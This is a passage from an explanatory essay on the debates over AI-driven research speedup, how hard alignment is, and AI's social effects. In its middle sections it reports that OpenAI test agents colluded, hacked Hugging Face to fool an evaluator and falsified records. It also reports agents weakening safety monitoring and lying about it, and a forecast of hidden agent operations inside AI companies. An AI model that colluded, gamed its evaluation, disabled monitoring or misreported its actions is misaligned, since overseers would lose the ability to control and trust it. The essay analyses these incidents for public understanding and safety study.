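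Anthropic staff informally report a similar speedup, about twelvefold, but people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Estimates can also be too low. METR (2026) thought that its follow-up trial was probably underestimating AI's benefits, because programmers left out the tasks for which they most wanted AI.

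In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once computing power for experiments is taken into account. He reasons that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to give them more of it. With Greenblatt's formula, doubling software progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if computing power stays the same, but only twice as much if computing power also doubles. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not cause the acceleration, but that does not rule out computing power for experiments as a cause. Someone on the fast side could answer that the gains from the extra chips should be attributed to AI, because AI made those chips worth using. Even so, a company cannot keep doubling its supply of chips every few months, so an acceleration that depends on doing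 so should slow down sooner than one that does not.

People who expect slow progress can also point out that a doubling may happen only once. Epoch AI found earlier that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, and attributed this mainly to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. People invented reasoning models, so acceleration alone does not prove that AI is improving AI. But reasoning models cannot easily explain METR's result, because they appeared during METR's comparison period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers another version of this objection, in which progress jumped once with Anthropic's Mythos model and then returned to its old rate. He thinks this is consistent with the public models, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out.

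Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives each side an argument in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than outsiders thought. This suggests that AI could improve a great deal without larger training runs. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports the argument that it will be a bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials to measure how far labour can replace computing power. The bottleneck argument would be much weaker if teams with many AI researchers and few chips progressed almost as fast as teams with plenty of chips, while the case for an explosion driven by software would be much weaker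 if the teams with few chips barely progressed.

Repeating METR's measurement in a year could also change minds on both sides. If progress at Anthropic went from twice to four times the old rate while computing power for experiments grew no faster than before, Narayanan and Kapoor would find it hard to call AI's development normal. If AI did nearly all the research and progress stayed at twice the old rate or slowed, Kokotajlo and Cotra would have to lower their expectations. If progress stayed at twice the old rate while people still did much of the work, the result would be harder to interpret, because ideas get harder to find and AI has to help more each year just to keep the rate steady.

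That measurement will be difficult. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure, and models score close to the maximum on the benchmarks in Anthropic's index. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the research AI does and how the company divides its computing power. Regular figures on how computing power is divided would help test Tadepalli's objection.

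### The 2008 dispute in hindsight

Events have settled some of what Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about, and made other parts irrelevant.

| Question | Yudkowsky in 2008 | Hanson in 2008 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can build advanced AI? | Possibly a small team | Many developers with large resources | Settled for Hanson so far: the leading models come from companies with enormous budgets |
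| Will digital copies of human brains come first? | No | Probably | Settled for Yudkowsky |
| Does AI need a few deep insights or a mass of specific knowledge? | Insights | Knowledge | Overtaken: general learning methods absorb huge amounts of human writing |
| How will AI improve AI? | It rewrites its own code | Through many separate improvements across the economy | Overtaken: AI helps run the experiments that produce the next model |
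| Will the feedback become explosive? | Yes, within one project | Possibly, across the economy | Open |
| Can one project leave the rest behind? | Yes | Very unlikely | Open |

Neither man's answer to the third question fits what happened. Yudkowsky can point out that one general method learned skills as different as poetry and programming, while Hanson can respond that it needed much of what people had written to learn them.

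On the last question, several companies still have models of similar ability, as Hanson would have expected. But Anthropic's redactions show that companies now keep their most useful findings from one another, which makes a large lead more likely. METR's figure is higher for Anthropic than for all developers together. This might look like the start of such a lead, but METR offers other explanations, such as that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

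Whether one project can leave the rest behind depends largely on how much AI speeds up its own development. Without that speedup, rivals can make up a three-month lead. If AI made progress ten times as fast, the same lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old rate.

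## The unfinished debate on how hard alignment is

A company whose AI sped up its own development would have less time to notice and correct an AI that pursued the wrong goals. How much that matters depends on how hard alignment is. That question has at least four parts, though people often treat it as one. Does training give a model the goals its developers intended? If it doesn't, can anyone detect the fault? Will methods that work on current models still work on far more capable ones? And if those methods fail, will people get a second chance?

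People can combine the answers in almost any way. Someone who thinks training often goes wrong may be calm because they also think faults are easy to find. Others may be afraid even though they think training usually works, because they believe a single failure could be irreversible.

### From natural selection to hard-wired goals

Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic about all four parts. In their 2025 book they compare training with natural selection, which favoured people who left many descendants but produced people who use contraception and eat artificial sweeteners. Developers likewise reward a model's behaviour without choosing the motives behind it. The wrong motives may cause no trouble until the AI has options it lacked during training. By then it may be capable enough to stop anyone from correcting it, so the first method people try on such an AI has to work.

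Researchers who consider alignment unsolved but workable can still be very worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports Amodei's September warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless companies spend more time on safeguards. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, these researchers think developers can find faults in today's models and learn to fix them before models become too powerful.

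OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example of this approach. OpenAI had trained a model to work on hard problems for long periods, and in May the model disproved a famous mathematical conjecture. When staff began using it, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The episode is encouraging because OpenAI detected the failures and had a second chance to fix them. It is less encouraging about training. OpenAI had trained the model not to give up, and Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026) that the model also persisted against the limits on its own work.

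Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope think the danger is largely misconceived. In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, they put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They point out that developers can read and change every number in a neural network, which no parent or employer can do with a person's brain. Training adjusts those numbers in whatever direction improves the result. If part of the network were devoted to a secret plot that didn't improve the result, training would tend to repurpose that part. This is a good argument against such plots, but it depends on training rewarding the right behaviour. If cheating raises a model's score, training will strengthen whatever produces the cheating.

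Yann LeCun reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him as wanting the designs he expects to replace language models to be "controllable and safe by design" instead of by fine-tuning. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he proposes hard-wiring a system's objectives so that it cannot produce anything that breaks its guardrails, and compares writing the guardrails to writing laws for people. Park Ji-eun (2026) reports for the South Korean news site iNews24 that he repeated his argument about gradual progress to an audience in Seoul in October and added that developers can fine-tune language models to avoid dangerous answers. His two remarks about fine-tuning are compatible if he thinks it is good enough for weak systems. Nobody has yet built a highly capable system with hard-wired objectives, so his proposal remains untested.

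Safety researchers were divided well before 2026. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research group FAR.AI in 2024, drew on interviews with 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted, at least to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two rejected it. The other eight can't be counted on either side because the interviews did not all cover the same topics. Many interviewees criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available to be interviewed. A common complaint was that the field relied too much on theory.

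### The agents' motives in July 2026

Two of the 17, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, later examined the fullest evidence so far of AI agents misbehaving. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI gave Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done, including the reasoning they wrote as they worked. (Words such as "believed" and "wanted" are shorthand here for what that reasoning contained.)

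The trouble began with tasks that were impossible by mistake. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had found a method that would produce the answer to any task in the test. However, they believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, while fewer were trying to steal answers. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully by submitting the answers they had, without attacking anyone.

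The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. But more than 90% of the 533 agents already exchanging messages when it began quickly joined in, partly because they were inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. At least one refused, and the version of the report posted on LessWrong quotes its reasoning that another agent's conduct was malicious.

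Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records, apparently as small tests of a way to mislead the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the findings, says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. That is somewhat reassuring, but the false entries could still mislead people who read the same records to investigate an incident.

The 1,200 agents were probably no more than 6% of those OpenAI launched. That small share does not show that the others would have behaved better, because they may have had solvable tasks or never noticed the messages. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI, which could redact what they published, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the questions that matter most for judging how hard alignment is, namely how the behaviour arose in training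 and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Later disclosures and the ordinary record

Within days of OpenAI's announcement of the July break-in, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests, and Meta reported a similar case in August, according to ABC News. OpenAI began publishing cases under a new disclosure policy in September and had published 19 by mid-October. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the latest four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

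Days later OpenAI described two more cases, covered in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the cause might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. This is a problem for people who expect developers to find and fix faults, because a developer who doesn't know why something happened can't be sure of having fixed it.

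OpenAI's agents behave much better in ordinary work. Before the July incident, OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to monitor tens of millions of interactions with its agents. AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them tests by staff. None reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for misbehaviour such as coherent scheming. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported on their own.

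This is probably the best evidence that current models usually behave as intended. Suppose OpenAI had monitored ten million independent interactions, missed nothing, and found no severe cases. We could then be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10 million such interactions are severe, but a company that ran a billion of them could still have up to about 300 severe cases. The calculation also applies only to situations like the ones OpenAI monitored, and a hacking test full of impossible tasks is very different from everyday programming.

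In its technical report on the break-in, OpenAI says that the guardrails in its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If so, the public was safer than the incident suggests. But a guardrail that stops a harmful action does not change what the model was trying to do, so this is evidence about containment, not about whether training gives models the right goals.

### How each side explained the break-in

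Yudkowsky and Soares were apparently unsurprised. Scott Alexander, who collected reactions from July in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, paraphrases Yudkowsky's usual response to such events as saying that he has imagined living through them so often that they no longer affect him. Soares's response, also in Alexander's paraphrase, was "too little, too late" when more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of pacing AI development. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* presents recent incidents as confirming arguments that had previously been theoretical.

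The agents' conduct fits the theory of instrumental convergence. They gathered information, broke into other computers and tried to influence their own evaluation, just to get a pass mark. Their conduct fits less well with the claim that training produces strange, unintended goals. Most of the agents seemed to want a good score, which training had presumably rewarded. Their willingness to fail for one another's benefit is harder to explain this way. In *Import AI 471*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, found this willingness the scariest part of the incident and wrote that his worry about humans losing a conflict with machines "just went up a lot".

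Buck Shlegeris, who takes the risk of an AI takeover very seriously, objected when many people he knew said the incident showed that current alignment techniques don't work. He called this argument invalid because he suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training. He wasn't sure such training would have prevented the attack, but he feared that people would overclaim and later look foolish. Alexander replied that Shlegeris was only guessing about the training, since OpenAI had said only that the models lacked its usual filters against hacking. Greenblatt's summary attributes about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had released to the public, and most of the rest to an internal model.

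Another writer, Fiora Starlight, blamed OpenAI in particular for pushing its models towards results without paying enough attention to their values, and thought Anthropic had done better. Anthropic's disclosure makes that comparison less convincing.

*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun had "zero concerns" about the incidents. He called them "totally preventable" and blamed the poor design of OpenAI's sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. The evidence supports him on this point. He also said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", which is hard to reconcile with the record. The test instructions were to use one intended method, and the agents knew they were going beyond it.

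Alexander noted that the agents disobeyed their instructions but did what their training had encouraged, "which is the whole problem". Belrose and Pope could accept this description. On their account, training is powerful and gave the agents the determination it rewarded, so developers should reward something else. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that nobody knows how to specify what to reward instead. The two sides disagree about whether developers can learn to reward the right thing, and the incident can't settle that because it only shows what happens when training rewards the wrong one.

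### Detecting hidden faults

Investigators could study the agents' motives only because the agents wrote down their reasoning in readable form. Beth Barnes of METR credited OpenAI, which avoids penalising models for what they write in their reasoning. Such penalties might teach a model to hide bad intentions while keeping them, though they would be tempting after an incident. Oddly, the agents that tampered with records of their actions seemed uninterested in hiding their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's policy may partly explain this.

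This source of evidence may be getting weaker. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI tested its later model GPT-6 Astra and found that the written reasoning could reveal substantially less about misbehaviour. Detection in July was also slow and depended partly on luck. Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the investigators discovered the tampering on their second-to-last day.

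Nobody knows how many AI agent incidents go unnoticed. METR grades incidents by how far an agent exceeded its task and how much it deceived people, but *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe ones. People who think alignment is workable can still point out that someone eventually caught every published incident, while pessimists worry about the unpublished ones.

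### From present models to future ones

People disagree about how much these incidents show, partly because they disagree about what advanced AI will be like. Seven of the people FAR.AI interviewed expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. One of the four, Daniel Filan, recalled that many people had once expected general AI to resemble AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, because it was then the most exciting breakthrough. He thought people might be making the same mistake about language models.

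If Filan is right, the behaviour of language models, good or bad, is weaker evidence about future AI than people assume. LeCun and Steven Byrnes both expect human-level AI to come from designs other than language models, but LeCun expects those designs to be safer and Byrnes expects them to be more ruthless. Two of the people interviewed argued for studying language models anyway, because researchers can't run experiments on systems that don't exist yet.

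Even if future AI resembles today's, good behaviour may become weaker evidence of harmless goals as models become more capable, because a model that wanted to avoid correction would also behave well when people were watching. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is concealing a harmful goal, and the model then passes ten tests. If the model is weak enough that the goal would show up in 20% of tests, the researcher should lower the estimate to about 4%. If it is so capable that the goal would show up in only 0.1% of tests, the estimate should stay at almost 30%.

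| Chance that a concealed goal shows up in a test | Estimate before | Estimate after ten clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 4.4% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 29.8% |

Optimists such as Belrose and Pope would reject the 30%, because they see no reason to expect training to produce a concealed goal. Other optimists would say that if capabilities rise gradually, researchers can improve the tests along with the models. Yudkowsky and Soares think that some model will eventually be able to defeat the tests and the people running them, and that nobody will know beforehand which one.

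The same problem affects evidence of bad behaviour. Alexander criticised the economist Tyler Cowen, who he thought was reassured by how little harm the break-in did. Alexander wrote that a mild cough is no reason to relax about early-stage cancer. The comparison works if misalignment, like cancer, is known to get worse. The two sides disagree about whether misalignment will get worse as AI becomes more capable, or whether developers will get better at correcting it.

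### A last clear warning?

OpenAI got a second chance after the July incident. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused training afterwards and that this was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI's technical report sets out plans to strengthen its security, monitor its agents' reasoning more closely and change how it trains them. LeCun thinks people will keep getting such chances. At a conference in Paris, he dismissed catastrophic security scenarios by pointing out that email had brought spam and scams and that people had fixed those too, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. But agents that tamper with their own records come closer than spam ever did to obstructing attempts to fix them.

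Cotra is much less confident. She began the investigation assuming that a few agents had escaped separately to steal answers, and was wrong about their number, their motives and how well they worked together. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that within six months, by about the end of February 2027, AI agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.

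Before taking over, the hidden agents could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to find them, while the company unwittingly gave them more computing power and more of its work. By the time of the takeover, governments and armed forces might depend on the company's AI. The July agents were not trying hard to hide from people, and Cotra doubts that future ones will leave such a clear trail.

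Her forecast is about what agents will be able to do by her deadline, so it could be right even if they haven't done it by then. But an evaluator could test the capability in a simulated company. If leading models made a full effort in early 2027 and clearly failed, that would count against her forecast.

Alexander is more hopeful about the near term. He has come to think that most people won't accept that an obvious problem will happen until it does, so each incident gives humanity another chance to respond. He doesn't expect this to help with a superintelligence, which would understand the pattern and avoid giving a warning. He and LeCun agree that people can learn from failures now, but disagree about whether that will continue.

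### Reading the evidence in advance

Judging by their arguments so far, the three sides would probably interpret some likely events as follows.

| Event | Failure by default | Unsolved but workable | Danger misconceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year passes without a serious incident | The agents may be hiding better | Safeguards may be working, if monitors are still reliable | The alarm was exaggerated |
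| Agents break into another company | Training still produces the wrong goals | Developers have another fault to study | Engineers built another leaky sandbox |
| A much more capable model passes every alignment test | It may have recognised the tests | This is encouraging if the tests can catch known faults | This is what good engineering should produce |

None of these events would settle much. A developer could learn more by testing Shlegeris's objection directly, giving impossible tasks to two versions of the same model, one with its full alignment training and one without, in an environment where neither could do harm. If the trained version almost never cheated or joined others in cheating, that would be good evidence that alignment training works on current models. If it cheated nearly as often as the other, Shlegeris's explanation for July would look much weaker.

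METR has proposed questions that would also help. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants investigators to ask whether they can trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and whether the developer's remedies reliably fix the cause. Suppose OpenAI traced the July behaviour to training tasks that rewarded cheating, removed those tasks and retrained the model. If the cheating then stopped and did not return in new situations, that would support the workable view, whereas cheating that kept returning in forms the new tests missed would support Yudkowsky and Soares.

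Researchers could test detection by planting a hidden fault in a model and asking a separate team to find it. If teams kept succeeding as models became more capable, the claim that nobody can detect hidden faults would become harder to defend. Yudkowsky and Soares could still object that a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by itself. To meet that objection, the sides would have to agree beforehand on how to plant the fault and how often the teams must find it.

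## The unfinished debate on social effects and priorities

An AI that does exactly what its users ask can still put people out of work or help a government spy on its citizens. So even if researchers solved alignment, people would still disagree about how quickly AI will change work and institutions, and about which harms to prevent first. The two questions are linked because governments can respond to harms as they appear if change takes decades, but may have to act before any harm occurs if change takes a few years or a single failure could do permanent damage.

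### Four stages from model to institution

The slow change that Narayanan and Kapoor predict is in diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use by people, firms and institutions. They divide the route from a new AI model to its effects on society into four stages, each with its own limits on speed. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

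| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers develop a model | Large language models | Computing costs, and a habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Companies turn it into products | A code editor with AI | Mistakes are costly, so AI can learn from real use only gradually, and organisations leave much of what they know unwritten |
| Users learn to work with it | Individuals making simple apps | People need time to change their routines and learn what can go wrong |
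| Institutions adapt | Extreme personalisation | Firms must reorganise and governments must change rules, which often takes collective action |

A model that does well in tests can still make a bad product. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a tool that the company Epic built to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already suspected.

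Narayanan and Kapoor consider institutional change the least predictable stage. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely affected productivity statistics. Factories gained much from it only after their owners rebuilt them around production lines and reorganised the work. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

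### Can capable agents remove the limits?

People who expect fast change can reply that these limits apply to tools, whereas a capable agent is more like a new employee. A firm that hires an accountant doesn't have to teach everyone else accounting. An agent could likewise build the product, operate it for the user, and learn a company's unwritten habits by asking the staff. The AI Futures Project has also argued that AI could help cut red tape.

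Narayanan and Kapoor's own evidence includes a limit on adoption that disappeared quickly. According to AI as Normal Technology, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on any given day almost a year after their release. OpenAI then made GPT-5 choose between models automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically without users having to learn anything new.

It is harder to see how an agent could do the same for institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor repeatedly find that AI speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation and other outside constraints still hold up the rest. They think faster work in competitive fields such as law may only escalate the contest. If both sides in a lawsuit file twice as many documents, the judge has twice as much to read. An agent could draft a better court procedure, but people would have to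 adopt it. The two sides therefore disagree most about the last stage, and about how much AI can achieve without waiting for it.

### Counting users and counting hours

According to a widely shared chart, ChatGPT reached 100 million users about two months after its release, and its use has grown enormously since. Narayanan and Kapoor find the chart misleading. They write in AI as Normal Technology that it mainly shows curious early users and that ChatGPT apparently took about another year to reach 200 million.

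People who expect rapid change can point out that few technologies have reached so many people so fast. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion". A count of weekly users includes both someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe a week and a programmer who works with AI all day. They cite a study that found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. That study is now more than two years old, and both sides would learn more from repeating it than from another user count.

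### Missing office jobs

Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The researchers estimate that if US white-collar employment had continued its 2005–2019 growth trend, there would now be about 33.4 million such jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual figure of about 31.9 million. They say that employers are mostly failing to hire people rather than laying them off.

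White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so a little under half of the gap is jobs that once existed. The rest are jobs that would have been created if employment had followed the trend, and their number depends on which trend is used.

The researchers doubt that AI explains the whole gap, because interest rates also rose and companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. The timing supports their doubts, since the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the decline in the main white-collar sectors to late 2022, when OpenAI had only just released ChatGPT and few firms could have reorganised around it. Entry-level hiring provides somewhat better evidence that AI is partly responsible. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly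 changed in the economy as a whole. But that average includes some of the years of heavy hiring, and the industries that use AI most may also have over-hired most.

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. They used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to identify the occupations most exposed to AI. After 2023, real wage growth in those occupations declined by 6.7% relative to the others. The decline was 24.3% for service workers, while top earners saw no significant change. Edlich and Slok detected no effect on employment, but their data cover only one company's AI and end in 2025, so they can't rule out a later fall in hiring.

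Each camp can use these figures to support its view. On the view in *AI 2027*, the missing jobs could be the start of automation. Narayanan and Kapoor expected heavy losses in particular occupations, and can point out that the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period. AI ethics researchers could cite the wage figures as evidence of harm that already falls on the people least able to bear it. Those who want faster development can reply that white-collar sectors are producing more with fewer workers, and that economies grow richer this way.

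A better test would compare firms that face the same interest rates and hired equally heavily during the pandemic but differ in how much they use AI. If the firms that use AI most had cut entry-level hiring much more than the others, AI would be the likely cause.

### Would more ideas mean faster science?

AI could move a bottleneck in science instead of removing it. If it helps scientists produce hypotheses faster but experiments don't get faster, untested hypotheses may pile up. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect hard limits wherever new knowledge depends on experiments with people or organisations, because society probably won't allow such experiments to multiply quickly.

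A laboratory's backlog of untested hypotheses can grow even while its science speeds up. Suppose a laboratory used to produce 10 hypotheses a month and test 8 of them, and with AI it produces 20 and tests 10. Its backlog now grows by 10 a month instead of 2, but it also tests 25% more hypotheses. To learn whether science has sped up, researchers would have to count completed tests.

Asking scientists for their impressions would not be enough, since the programmers in METR's 2025 trial were badly wrong about how much time AI saved them.

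### Kokotajlo's forecast for 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* offers a rare chance to compare old predictions with what happened. Collier (2026) went through it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

| Subject | Forecast in 2021 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | By 2025, developers improve AI by having it work longer on each answer and combining several AIs | Right |
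| Technical | In 2025, agents browse the internet and use computers, after training on games such as Diplomacy | Right about the agents, wrong about the training |
| Technical | New factories ease the chip shortage in 2024 | Wrong: the shortage got worse |
| Social | The United States and China fight over chip restrictions in 2024 | Right, but it began in 2022 |
| Social | Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots in 2026 | Too low: Kokotajlo now puts the number in the billions |
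| Social | AI propaganda spreads, and left and right use separate technology by 2026 | Mostly wrong |

The technical predictions were more accurate, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's capabilities are easier to foresee than its effects on society. Kokotajlo thinks politics may explain his worst miss. In 2021 he expected technology companies to keep steering public debate to the left and conservatives to build their own systems in response. Instead, several companies stopped, and some changed sides. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's point that social effects depend on choices people have yet to make.

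Kokotajlo, though, overestimated propaganda and underestimated everyday use, so the record does not show that social effects arrive more slowly than forecasters expect. He now calls it a "myth" that people like him underestimate how slowly the physical world changes. But when Collier asked about physical things, he answered mostly by talking about how widely people use AI, and the main physical prediction they discussed, about chip factories, was too optimistic.

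Kokotajlo was also reviewing his own work, and he admits that some of his predictions were too vague to score. But he explicitly predicted that AI would not yet have raised economic growth in 2026. Derek Thompson cites average growth and unemployment below 5% as signs that AI is behaving normally, but average growth is also consistent with Kokotajlo's prediction.

### Building resilience

The dispute about speed affects which harms people want to tackle first. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance and the concentration of power matter far more than an AI takeover. They think these harms come from people and organisations using AI to pursue their own interests. AI ethics researchers list much the same harms, and some of them add that talk of extinction distracts from these problems. A review on Jotwell,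 where legal scholars discuss one another's work, notes that the case for AI as a normal technology is not an argument against laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the response to catastrophic risks. For example, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* suggests that governments could pay people to find security flaws in the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, and require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. These measures work whether or not an attacker uses AI. Restrictions on AI models, by contrast, fail as soon as someone steals a model or trains a similar one cheaply.

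They admit that improving computer security was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They also admit that resilience has been hard to win support for, because it needs money and cooperation from many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. This weakens their case somewhat. A fair comparison would be between the resilience governments are likely to pay for and the restrictions they are likely to enforce.

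Most resilience measures would help whichever side is right, as would the transparency laws that both sides support. The exception is making powerful AI widely available, including by releasing models openly. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour this because it prevents a few companies from holding all the power and gives defenders good tools. But they accept that it could make a superintelligence harder to control, so a compromise on this point may satisfy neither side.

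People's views on policy do not always follow from their views on AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that AI is a normal technology, but says they may be right about policy. It argues that because AI is abnormal, the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

### Banning superintelligence

US senator Bernie Sanders and representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. It would permanently ban the development and use of superintelligence, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". It was unclear at the time how much support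 the bill would get, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill has not become law.

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites the July break-in, which the bill's sponsors say OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover. The sponsors also say the bill would hold OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to their promises to stop if their technology outgrew their safeguards. The more general argument for acting first is that resilience depends on surviving the shock, so it can help a hospital restore its records after a cyberattack but can't help anyone recover from extinction.

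Some of the disagreement over the bill may come from how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, includes any AI that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is closer to most definitions of AGI than to AI that far exceeds the best humans, and some people would say that today's models already qualify. Someone could therefore support a ban on AI that far exceeds the best humans but oppose this bill. A second definition, AI capable of disempowering humanity, fits the sponsors' fear better, but inspectors would find it hard to test for.

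Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens those not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal government procedures. The bill is clearly precautionary, but it doesn't bypass normal procedures, since Congress would have to pass it. Whether it burdens the wrong people depends on the danger. If terrorists misuse a company's model, the terrorists are to blame. But if a company builds an AI that escapes its control, the company is directly responsible, so the objection that the bill burdens the wrong people is much weaker.

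Kapoor and Narayanan's objection about enforcement is stronger. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military action, and that was with inspectors able to look for the enriched uranium a bomb needs. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such bottleneck for AI, because the methods are widely known and openly released models are only months behind the best ones. Supporters of a ban can reply that training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which governments can track. For this reason, the bill would use export controls and seek international agreements. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how long a ban could delay superintelligence, since a few months would hardly justify the ban's drawbacks but 20 years might.

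### Agreeing on the facts and choosing differently

The choice also depends on how likely a catastrophe is, whether people could reverse the harm, and what they would lose by delaying. Suppose Anna and Ben agree on these invented figures. Without a ban, there is a 2% chance that superintelligence will kill all eight billion people. A ten-year ban would cut the chance to 1%, but it would also delay medical advances that would save ten million lives a year, so 100 million lives would be lost in total.

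Ben counts only people alive today. He calculates that the ban saves 1% of eight billion lives, or 80 million on average. That is fewer than the 100 million lives lost because of it, so he opposes it. Anna also counts 100 billion people who would live later if humanity survived. She calculates that the ban saves 1% of 108 billion lives, or 1.08 billion, so she supports it. The table shows what happens when one of the facts changes.

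| Facts they agree on | Lives saved, by Ben's count | Lives saved, by Anna's count | Lives lost to delay | Who supports the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
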